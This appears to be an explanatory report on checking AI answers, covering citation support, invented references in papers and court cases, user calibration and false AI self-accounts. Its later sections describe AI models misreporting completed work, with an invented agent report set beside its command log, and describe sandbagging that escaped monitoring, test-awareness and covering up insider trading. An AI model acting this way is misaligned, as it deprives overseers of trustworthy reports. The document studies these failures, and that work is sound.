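In September 2026 Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google and collected the AI Overviews that appeared. They used a program called HallOumi to compare each statement with the pages it cited. It found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could check. In a sample of 100 statements, the program accepted fewer than human judges did, so the researchers adjusted the figure to 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%.

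In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI overview's advice was to keep the child awake, but that advice did not appear on any of the pages it cited.

The 56.7% is close to a precision score, though it counts statements and not individual citations. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation at all. Including them gives an approximate recall:

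0.567 × 12,175 / (12,175 + 4,996) ≈ 0.40

Only about 40% of the factual statements had a citation that supported them, excluding those whose cited pages the researchers could not fully read.

Fewer claims may lack support when the questions are simpler. Agnoli and colleagues mention a study of non-medical searches in which only 11% of claims lacked support. Their own questions came from a benchmark of realistic health conversations and were longer than most Google searches.

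They also scored the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate (correlation 0.01), and those without any citations scored about the same as the rest. The answers may have come mostly from the model's training, or the system may have found the citations after writing the answers, but they could not determine which. Links are therefore not evidence that a health answer is correct.

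The overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages among Google's top five ordinary results. They also cited weaker sources, with more commercial health sites such as WebMD and fewer academic and government ones, but the differences on standard criteria for credible websites were small.

A model's claims are easier to check when it quotes the exact words it relies on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this the main test in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 14 models sections of four heart and diabetes guidelines, asked 222 clinical questions, and told the models to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked whether each quotation was genuine, and a language model judged whether it supported the whole claim. The table shows seven of the models.

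| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by the quotation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% |

The larger models rarely misquoted a guideline they were given. Their quotations fell short mainly by supporting only part of the claim, for example by giving a dose but not the patients it applies to. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the claims that its own quotations did not fully support therefore had a basis in the guidelines, but a clinician who sees only those quotations cannot tell which claims do.

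### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of AI answers about news. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common were serious sourcing faults, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, which affected 31% of answers, while 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

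The 31% combines different levels of error. A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists invented links, unverifiable sourcing claims, and agency stories credited to the wrong outlet. A reader can detect an invented link by clicking on it, but may need to know how news agencies work to see that a newspaper did not write a story it published.

The Columbia Journalism Review ran a narrower test earlier in 2025. It gave eight AI search tools passages from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. More than 60% of the answers were wrong. The assistants seem to have improved since an earlier, smaller BBC study, although the EBU and BBC warn that the results are not directly comparable. All these tests are at least a year old, so they are a weak guide to current products.

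### Invented references in scientific papers

Invented references appear in research papers even though researchers know their field's literature and sign their names to the result. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Some real references never match a database, so they counted as invented only the excess over the rate of unmatched titles before chatbots became common. By August 2025, this excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers, and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive of social science drafts. If the trend continued to December, the four archives would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

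*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit in *The Lancet* that found a much lower rate of invented references, about one in 24,000 (4,046 among 97.1 million references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026). Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is about one in 370. The *Lancet* audit covered earlier papers, from when the problem was rarer, and checked only references with an identification number, so its count is probably a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' method covers more references but cannot show that any particular one is invented.

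Both studies found a steep rise in fabricated references. In the *Lancet* audit, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 fabricated references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

Knowing how language models work does not prevent people from citing sources that do not exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found that nearly 300 papers at three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 had at least one invented reference. Badalova and Mayr report that in 2026 one of those conferences found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 papers it had already accepted.

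Experience in the field may help people spot invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors whose papers contained them had published less than comparable researchers, 27% less in PubMed Central and 62% less in arXiv, an archive of physics, mathematics and computing drafts. However, newer researchers may also use chatbots more, which would produce the same pattern.

Reviewers and editors removed few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also compared 2,241 biology drafts that had unmatched references with the versions later published in journals. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references.

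Automatic checkers find most invented references but raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references, of which 33 were invented or otherwise faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 of the faulty ones. At RefChecker's false-alarm rate, an editor checking 1,000 biomedical references, of which perhaps three were invented, would have about 500 false alarms to clear. The test used only three documents, so that rate could be quite different elsewhere.

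### Court filings

Lawyers can check whether a case exists by typing its name into a legal database, and their professional rules require them to verify what they file. Many still cite cases that do not exist. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on invented material. It held 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Some involve people who represented themselves.

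The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI tools, and does not think there are many cases, all things considered. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because cases can reach the database late. Excluding the 1,390 cases from 2026, the database now has 944 cases, but it had only about 712 when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) appeared at the end of December.

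In June 2026 Sharion Aycock, a federal judge in Mississippi, penalised the lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit. A Louisiana lawyer had sued the city of Aberdeen over legal fees. When Judge Aycock read the written arguments, she could not find six of the cases they cited, four from the city's lawyers and two from the plaintiff's. Her *Order to Show Cause* (2025) required the lawyers to bring copies of the cases to court, but they could not, because AI had invented all six.

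The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* describes how four lawyers failed to catch invented cases. On each side, a lead lawyer from another state used AI without checking the output, and a local lawyer signed without reviewing the citations. All four learned of the invented cases from the judge. The plaintiff's lead lawyer said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but Judge Aycock did not believe her. The city's lead lawyer had attended training that covered AI, and her firm's policy required her to verify the software's output. She had also used a research tool that was not designed to cover Mississippi law.

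Judge Aycock fined the plaintiff's lead lawyer $2,500 and the city's lead lawyer $3,500, and barred both from her court's district for two years. She fined the local lawyers $1,000 each, removed them from the case, and referred all four lawyers to disciplinary authorities. Two months after the hearing, the plaintiff's lead lawyer had cited more invented legal authorities in a filing in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

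All four could have detected the error by searching for each case. Expertise does not protect against this kind of error if the expert does not check the citations.

The city's lead lawyer argued that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were fake. Judge Aycock gave her no credit for this, quoting an Alabama judge who had called such a coincidence "a stroke of pure luck". That judge had also warned that leniency would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of their conclusions to skip checking their citations.

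Checking that a cited case exists does not show whether it is quoted or described accurately. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early example from 2023, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts ten instances of fabricated case law, but also one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, reports that a federal appeals court said in February that the problem often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* gives the example of a real case that appears in a database search and concerns a related area of law, but does not support the point. A lawyer has to read the decision and understand what the court decided to discover that.

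Sources written by people can be unreliable too. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*, a news story about the Mississippi case, swaps two fines, reporting $3,500 for the plaintiff's lead lawyer and $2,500 for the city's. A citation for those amounts would accurately quote a real article that supports the claim, but a reader who checked the judge's order would find the error.

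## Overestimating what an AI knows about a subject

The man with the sore knee might ask the clinic's chat window a few more questions, find the answers sensible, and conclude that it knows about medicines. His conclusion also covers answers he hasn't seen, so it can be wrong even if every answer so far was right. Checking those answers will not expose the mistake.

A fluent, detailed and confident answer sounds as if it came from someone who knows the subject. When a person gives the answer, this impression is often right, because few people can talk at length about kidney disease without having studied it. People also generalise from one ability to another. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar. You might expect that friend to be good at constructing sentences too, even if you had never asked them about it.

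Chatbots encourage the same habit by offering every function in one window. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which people saw AI agents as a single intelligence despite evidence to the contrary. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), users formed an early impression of a system's reliability on one task and applied it to others.

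### The calibration gap and discrimination

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge whether a model's answer is right. In two experiments, 301 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional difficulty, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions.

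The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, a number that chatbot users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 tax questions and gets 65 right, while its user is on average 80% confident in the answers. The user is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The table groups the answers by the user's confidence.

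| Whose confidence | Higher-confidence answers | Lower-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | 90% for 50 answers, 37 of them right | 70% for 50 answers, 28 of them right |
| The model's | 90% for 50 answers, 44 of them right | 46% for 50 answers, 21 of them right |

Calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

user: 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.74| + 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.56| = 0.15

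model: 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.88| + 0.5 × |0.46 − 0.42| = 0.03

The calibration gap is the difference between the two, here 0.12. The model's probabilities were close to the truth, but its wording did not convey them to the user.

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The user in the example scores 0.60 and the model 0.75. Someone who was 65% sure of every answer would have perfect calibration but a discrimination score of only 0.5, and could not tell which answers to check.

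The real results for discrimination were close to this example, with scores between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' probabilities and between 0.59 and 0.60 for the participants. Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

The amount of overconfidence may not carry over to ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged evenly from low to high, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to easier questions might reasonably have expected higher accuracy. People's difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones is harder to explain by the choice of questions, because the models' probabilities separated the same answers much better.

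### Longer explanations and wording that matches confidence

In the second experiment, the explanations varied in length and in how much certainty they expressed. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest versions gave only the answer and a level of certainty. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest versions, not a meaningful difference.

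Participants did respond to phrases such as "I am not sure", so the researchers simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its probabilities. They kept only the ratings where the two agreed, such as when a low-confidence answer had doubtful wording or a high-confidence answer had certain wording. Both gaps narrowed for all three models.

However, better-matched wording did not help participants answer more questions correctly. They could tell which answers were doubtful but did not know enough to replace them. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants overruled the model, they were right on 33% of those questions and the model was right on 39%.

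People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not significantly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it (0.600 against 0.579). This is a weak test of domain expertise, because the participants were members of the public who rated themselves. But it suggests that feeling knowledgeable about a subject is not enough to judge an AI's answers on it.

### Generalising from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied what people infer about a language model from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely the model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments about questions from 79 tasks.

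People generalise selectively. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change their estimate for the other. They were more likely to revise that estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one.

When people did generalise, they could be badly wrong. Llama 2, a 2023 model, correctly worked out which positions football players were in after some of them swapped. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identically worded puzzle, but it got that one wrong. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic.

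Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show that a more capable model can give users worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who understands the first model's limits asks it only arithmetic questions, and 100% of the answers are right. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may assume that it can do all mathematics. If that user asks equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, only 67% of the answers are right.

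To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a program to predict people's judgments and compared its predictions with eight models' answers. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model that seems more than 50% likely to be right, but worst for a user who requires 99%. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model scored only 0.392, so this is slight evidence that more capable models are worse for cautious users. All eight models are also old.

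### How sure models are of their own answers

When a user asks a chatbot how sure it is, its answer may not match its accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, using 11 models and six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Like people, they tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

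In one test, models used a person's sex and current age to guess the age at which they would die, then estimated the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, the models put that chance at 34.2% on average, but it was actually 9.6%. Across all versions of the test, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models. Reasoning models had an average confidence of 53.5% and an average score of 54.2%, while chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% and an average score of 52.8%.

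A model's stated confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models the same answers either as the model's own or as the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for the model's "own" answers, depending on how the researchers asked. Confidence matched accuracy more closely when they presented the answers as the user's. This may be partly because they tested all four options for each question, three of which were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped.

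Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found that seeing a model's answer made people's own answers more accurate but also made people more overconfident. Also showing them the model's stated confidence increased their overconfidence further without significantly improving accuracy.

### Uneven ability

A language model can solve problems that are hard for people and still fail at ones that are easy for them. In 2026, models produced results in mathematics and physics that would make a human expert's reputation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-open mathematical problems and scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and quotes the AI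 commentator Ethan Mollick, who describes the model as "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence with uneven abilities).

The same generation of models did less well at office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked the results by the criteria they apply to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

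Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them fully met the staff standard on any task, not even the two that top Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

This standard is strict, since an output that meets most of the criteria still fails. Epoch AI had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the remaining tasks are skewed towards those that models cannot yet do. The results still show that a user cannot infer from a model's success at mathematics that it can plan an experiment well.

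Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones that require judgment, probably because developers can most easily train models on tasks that software can grade. But this pattern is not dependable. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark covering 11 fields but found it bad at software engineering.

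Uneven ability can also lead people to underestimate a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is an underlying capacity, and performance, which is how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A model that has the competence may still fail once because of the wording or format of the question. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word and decides that it can't do mathematics is also generalising too far.

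### How physicists dismissed a fringe paper

Collins and Thorne argue that models lack an important part of expert knowledge because experts never write it down. Their main evidence is a fringe paper by a physics professor, which claimed that the standard detectors could not detect gravitational waves. Collins sent it to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists, who all decided not to study it further.

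Collins and Thorne list eight grounds for the decision. The first is Collins's sociological explanation, and the other seven came from the physicists. The right-hand column gives written evidence that a model with a search tool might use instead, and is not part of their argument.

| Ground for dismissal | Possible written evidence |
|---|---|
| Training had directed the physicists' attention elsewhere | Which papers specialists cite |
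| Unspoken aspects of style | The style of many other papers |
| They had never heard of the journal | How often specialists cite the journal |
| They had never heard of the author | The author's publications |
| They had never come across this article or a similar one by the author | A literature search |
| The author had accomplished little in science | Publications and citations |
| The journal and paper drew on a small, closed circle of authors and citations | Citation records |
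| It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, long out of date | Decades of published replies |

Physicists learn to make these judgments during their training and by talking within closed groups of specialists. Collins and Thorne call this tacit knowledge, which people use without spelling it out. Models learn mainly from text, so they are weakest on the newest science, which specialists have discussed but hardly written about.

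Collins and Thorne accept that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources. But they object that a model relying on what is common in the literature would reject every radical idea, good or bad. Physicists sometimes make exceptions, as when they seriously considered a claim by Joe Weber, an established member of the field, that his type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed.

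The argument explains well how the physicists decided, but Collins and Thorne do not report asking a model to judge the paper. As the table suggests, a model might have dismissed the paper on written evidence alone. A harder test would be a flawed new paper by a respected author in a good journal, because most of that evidence would wrongly suggest the paper was sound.

### The new Monty Hall test

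Researchers tested models on a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle. A car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. The contestant picks a box. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining one. The first pick has a 1/3 chance of being right, so switching wins the car with probability 2/3.

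In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors in the Monty Hall problem were made of glass. It still advised switching, even though the contestant could see the car. Later versions gave the right answer. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed the glass doors online or developers had corrected the answer by hand, not because ChatGPT's reasoning had improved. They therefore needed a version of the problem that nobody had discussed.

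In April 2025 the researchers asked 20 models about survivors of an apocalypse who play the Monty Hall game. All 20 advised switching. The researchers also explained the original puzzle to people and then asked them about the survivors. All ten people whose replies were counted considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. A survivor who wants a goat should keep the first box, which contains one with probability 2/3.

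The contrast is weaker than it looks. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and excluded four, including a "yes" and a "no" given without explanation. Switching is also correct for a contestant who still wants the car, as three of the remaining ten respondents pointed out. The respondents may have guessed that the apocalypse was there for a reason. The test shows that models in early 2025 missed a possible implication of the story, but it does not show that they fail to reason about anything new.

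Collins and Thorne go further and conclude that models fail on any new kind of question that nobody has written about. Recent research results contradict the strong form of this claim. An open problem may have a large literature, but that literature doesn't contain the solution, so a model that solves the problem has done more than repeat what people wrote.

Their paper allows that computers may contribute new knowledge in "hypernormal" fields, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving predefined puzzles. Much of mathematics could fit that description, since mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof. Theoretical physics fits it less well. If every field in which AI succeeds turns out to be hypernormal, no result could count against the argument.

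A model that can solve one of a field's open problems may still be a poor guide to which recent papers specialists take seriously. For example, an outsider who asks a chatbot about a new controversy in physics may get a fair-minded summary that gives a fringe paper far more weight than specialists would. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar failure of judgment when it misread its own faulty experiment.

### Whether a reliable source can still be unsafe

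Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that generative AI is usually accurate. But he argues that nobody gains knowledge just by trusting it, even when the answer is true, because knowledge requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false.

High probability does not guarantee safety in this sense. A parachute that opens 99% of the time is still unsafe if a design flaw makes it nearly fail every time. Similarly, if you conclude from the enormous odds against your lottery ticket that it lost, you are almost certainly right, but you don't know that it lost, because a few balls falling differently would have made it the winner. You could know by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the right numbers.

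Pritchard likens generative AI to the bad parachute. It usually gives true answers because it imitates people who give them. But it has what the historian Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference", a lack of concern for truth, so it can easily give false answers too, as its invented facts and sources show.

The best reply is that indifference to truth alone cannot make a source unsafe. People learn the temperature from a thermometer, which has no concern for truth, a comparison Pritchard also uses. A source is unsafe if it could easily have given a wrong answer to the particular question. A model's answers can therefore be safe on one topic and unsafe on another. It will probably give the right date for Einstein's birthday however the user words the question, but it might give almost any date for an obscure person's birthday.

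Pritchard could answer that the user believes both dates for the same reason, that the chatbot gave them, and that this reason easily leads to error. That seems right about a user who trusts every answer, but one who knows which questions the model handles well has a better reason for believing the first date. Pritchard also accepts that people can gain knowledge from AI if they have independent support for its answers, which again requires knowing something besides the answer.

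### How many answers to sample

Domain expertise lets someone find out how much a model knows by marking a sample of its answers. Suppose a pharmacist asks 20 questions about drug interactions and every answer is right. If the model's true error rate were 14%, a run of 20 right answers would happen only about 5% of the time:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

The pharmacist can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 right answers in a row. After a single right answer the limit is 95%, so one success is very little evidence of how well the AI knows a whole subject.

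The calculation assumes that the sample resembles the questions people will ask. A pharmacist would include questions about patients with kidney disease and about recent changes in guidance, where a model is more likely to fail. Someone without this expertise may not think of those questions and could not mark the answers.

Experience with AI helps a user judge how far the result applies. An experienced user knows that good answers about drug interactions don't show that the model can calculate a child's dose or read a blood test. They would test a new sample of answers for each kind of task, and again when the developer changes the model. But that experience alone isn't enough to tell which answers are wrong. Steyvers et al. and Vafa et al. recruited members of the public, so neither study tested people who had both kinds of expertise.

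The man with the sore knee could test Dana with a question he can check himself, such as the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, which is printed on the packet. A right answer would tell him very little about whether to trust Dana on ibuprofen and lisinopril, because many leaflets and web pages give the paracetamol figure.

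## False accounts of what an AI can do, has done and why

Dana's reply ended with "I've checked your medication list", a statement about what the system had done. Such statements can be false in four ways.

| False account | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| An ability or tool the system lacks | A chatbot with no phone line offers to ring the surgery | The product's settings or documentation |
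| Denial of an ability it has | "I can't open attachments", in a product that reads PDFs | The documentation, or trying it |
| An action it did not take | "I've checked your list", with no connection to any list | A record of what the software did |
| Reasons that did not produce the answer | Citing a trial when the answer followed the user's hopes | Asking again with one thing changed |

Researchers have done the least to measure false accounts of what an AI can do and what it has done. Of the 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, 42% test claims about the world, and few test models' statements about their own abilities.

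### How a reply and an action come apart

A language model produces only text. To use a tool that a product gives it, such as a file reader, the model writes a request in a set format. The program around the model recognises the request, carries it out and returns the result. "I've checked your medication list" is ordinary text, which the model can produce even if it never made a request or the request failed.

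People who can look things up wrote much of the text that models learn from. When a receptionist writes that she has looked at a patient's file, she usually has. A model is therefore likely to write the same sentence in a chat about medicines, even if it has no access to files. Invented careers, such as the neurosurgeon's residency, probably have the same origin.

A model may deny having an ability because it learned from many replies by earlier chatbots that could not browse the web or open a picture, and its training data cannot show which tools a clinic will connect later. Developers usually list the tools in instructions that the user doesn't see, but the model may still produce the old disclaimer. A user who believes it may copy out forty pages by hand. Shi and colleagues also consider it possible that a model deliberately understates its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.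 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public safety report on that model, describes tests in which Astra underperformed when instructed to and the monitoring software did not detect it.

An AI may promise to keep working after the chat ends, and whether it can depends on the product. An ordinary chatbot cannot, because nothing runs between messages. But in September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", agents that can keep such a promise because they have their own cloud computer, handle recurring work and follow up by text message or email. Someone with years of experience of older chatbots might wrongly dismiss a dot's promise, but a list of its scheduled tasks would show whether the work is scheduled.

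The man can test Dana's statement without technical knowledge by asking what else is on his list. If the reply names an unusual drug that he has not mentioned, the system almost certainly has access to the list. A common drug could be a lucky guess, and a drug he has never taken suggests that the reply is invented or the list is wrong. Even a correct answer would not show that the drugs had been checked for interactions.

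### A report beside the record

In this invented example, the clinic's technician asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands, to repair the chat window's connection to the medication lists. The agent finishes with a tidy report. The technician then opens the surrounding program's log of every command the agent ran.

| The agent's report | The record |
|---|---|
| It read the whole lookup program | It opened the first 200 of 640 lines |
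| It ran the full set of 48 tests | It ran one file containing 8 tests |
| All tests passed | 8 passed, and no command ran the other 40 |
| It confirmed the repair on a live medication list | It tried to connect once, and the server refused |
| It will watch for errors overnight | It scheduled no task, and the session ended at 16:42 |

An experienced programmer who saw only the report would find little to object to, because the repair sounds sensible and the project does have 48 tests. Rerunning the tests would show whether they pass now, which may be all the technician needs. But nobody can rerun a check that should have happened before a patient took a tablet, so the record is the only evidence of whether it happened.

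A record of what an AI agent did must come from the program that ran its commands, because the model can write "48 passed" in the format of a real test result, and a log pasted into its reply is also text the model wrote. The program's record shows that a test ran, but someone who understands the code has to judge whether the test was any good and whether the agent had edited it to make it pass.

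### Why training can reward false reports

Grading can reward false reports as well as guesses. If the grader (often another program) reads only the final report, a false "done" scores as well as a true one. Suppose an honest "I couldn't finish" earns 0 points, an undetected false report earns 1, and a detected one loses k. If the grader checks the record in a share c of cases, a false report earns on average

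(1 − c) − c × k

This is above zero whenever c < 1/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3 points, false reports gain points on average unless the grader checks at least a quarter of them. Real training is more complicated, but the calculation shows why a penalty alone may not be enough when the grader checks few reports.

### Measured rates of false reports

The best-known early study is *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which the research lab Transluce published in April 2025. Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code, yet the model often described running code, sometimes on its own laptop. In one conversation, it gave a number that it claimed to have confirmed was prime. When the user objected that it was not, the model blamed a copying mistake.

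Transluce suggested one cause, invisible to users, of these false accounts. OpenAI's system dropped the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how the model had reached an answer, it had to produce an account without a record of that reasoning.

Most of the more recent figures come from OpenAI, which compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table's data on falsified labels come from Apollo Research, an outside group that tested a nearly finished version of Astra.

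| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Did not mention that its search tool was unavailable | 77.8% | 1.6% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Minor misconduct of any kind in simulated coding work | 19.5% | 13.6% |

In a separate test of coding tasks, OpenAI counted how often models falsely claimed to have completed actions, had access to tools, verified something or worked in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol made such false claims four times as often as Astra.

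The improvement is large, but these rates don't show how often an ordinary user will get a false report. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, and ran both the coding and search tests without the standard instructions that discourage dishonesty in its products. An earlier version of the search test found a tenfold difference between the models, compared with nearly fiftyfold in the table. Apollo warns against drawing strong conclusions from Astra's low rates. In about half of the samples at the highest effort setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and it may behave differently when it doesn't mention this.

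The last row is closest to everyday work, because OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own employees. However, that row covers many kinds of low-severity misconduct. The card lists overstated confidence and overclaimed success as typical examples but does not report their share of the flags.

Even a single false report can do more than minor harm. According to the news site Forkast, the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes a case in which the model updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although nobody had done the work. A physicist reading the draft might find the equation entirely reasonable and so not suspect that the claim was false.

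Developers have also tried training models to own up. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduces an early method that trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests of hallucination. The model hallucinated and confessed 39.2% of the time, hallucinated without confessing 2.9% of the time, and confessed to a hallucination that had not happened 11% of the time. It therefore confessed to most of its hallucinations:

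39.2 / (39.2 + 2.9) ≈ 93%

But a good many confessions were false:

11 / (39.2 + 11) ≈ 22%

A confession is a useful reason to check the record, but a user who discarded every answer that came with a confession would lose some sound ones. The method also misses faulty behaviour that the model does not identify as wrong.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

If the man asks Dana why a week of ibuprofen is fine, the reply might cite the 2021 trial. The trial could be a good reason, but it may not be why the model gave that answer. He had written that he only needed the tablets for a few days, and the model may have given the answer he seemed to want.

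A model computes each word through billions of calculations that don't appear in its reply. When a user asks for its reasons, the model continues the conversation, which contains the question and the answer but not those calculations. It is therefore likely to give a plausible justification even if something else determined the answer.

To test an explanation, researchers change one thing in the question and see whether the answer changes with it. They might ask 100 multiple-choice questions, then ask them again with the line "I think it's B" added. Suppose 30 answers switch to B. Since only the added line differs, it probably caused most of the switches. The researchers then read the 30 explanations and calculate

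acknowledgment rate = switched answers whose explanation mentions the line / all switched answers

If six of the 30 explanations mention the line, the rate is 20%. The other 24 give reasons about the subject, and each might persuade a reader who saw it alone.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) gave models worked examples in which the right option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) added hints to questions. Two models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hints they used 25% and 39% of the time on average.

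Some answers in these experiments change by chance, so researchers also need to ask the unaltered question several times. The experiments detect only the influences that someone thought to plant, so researchers can learn little about, for example, the effect of a person's name from a high acknowledgment rate for hints.

Most unfaithful explanations are probably side effects of training, but some may be strategic. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model traded on inside information and then covered it up.

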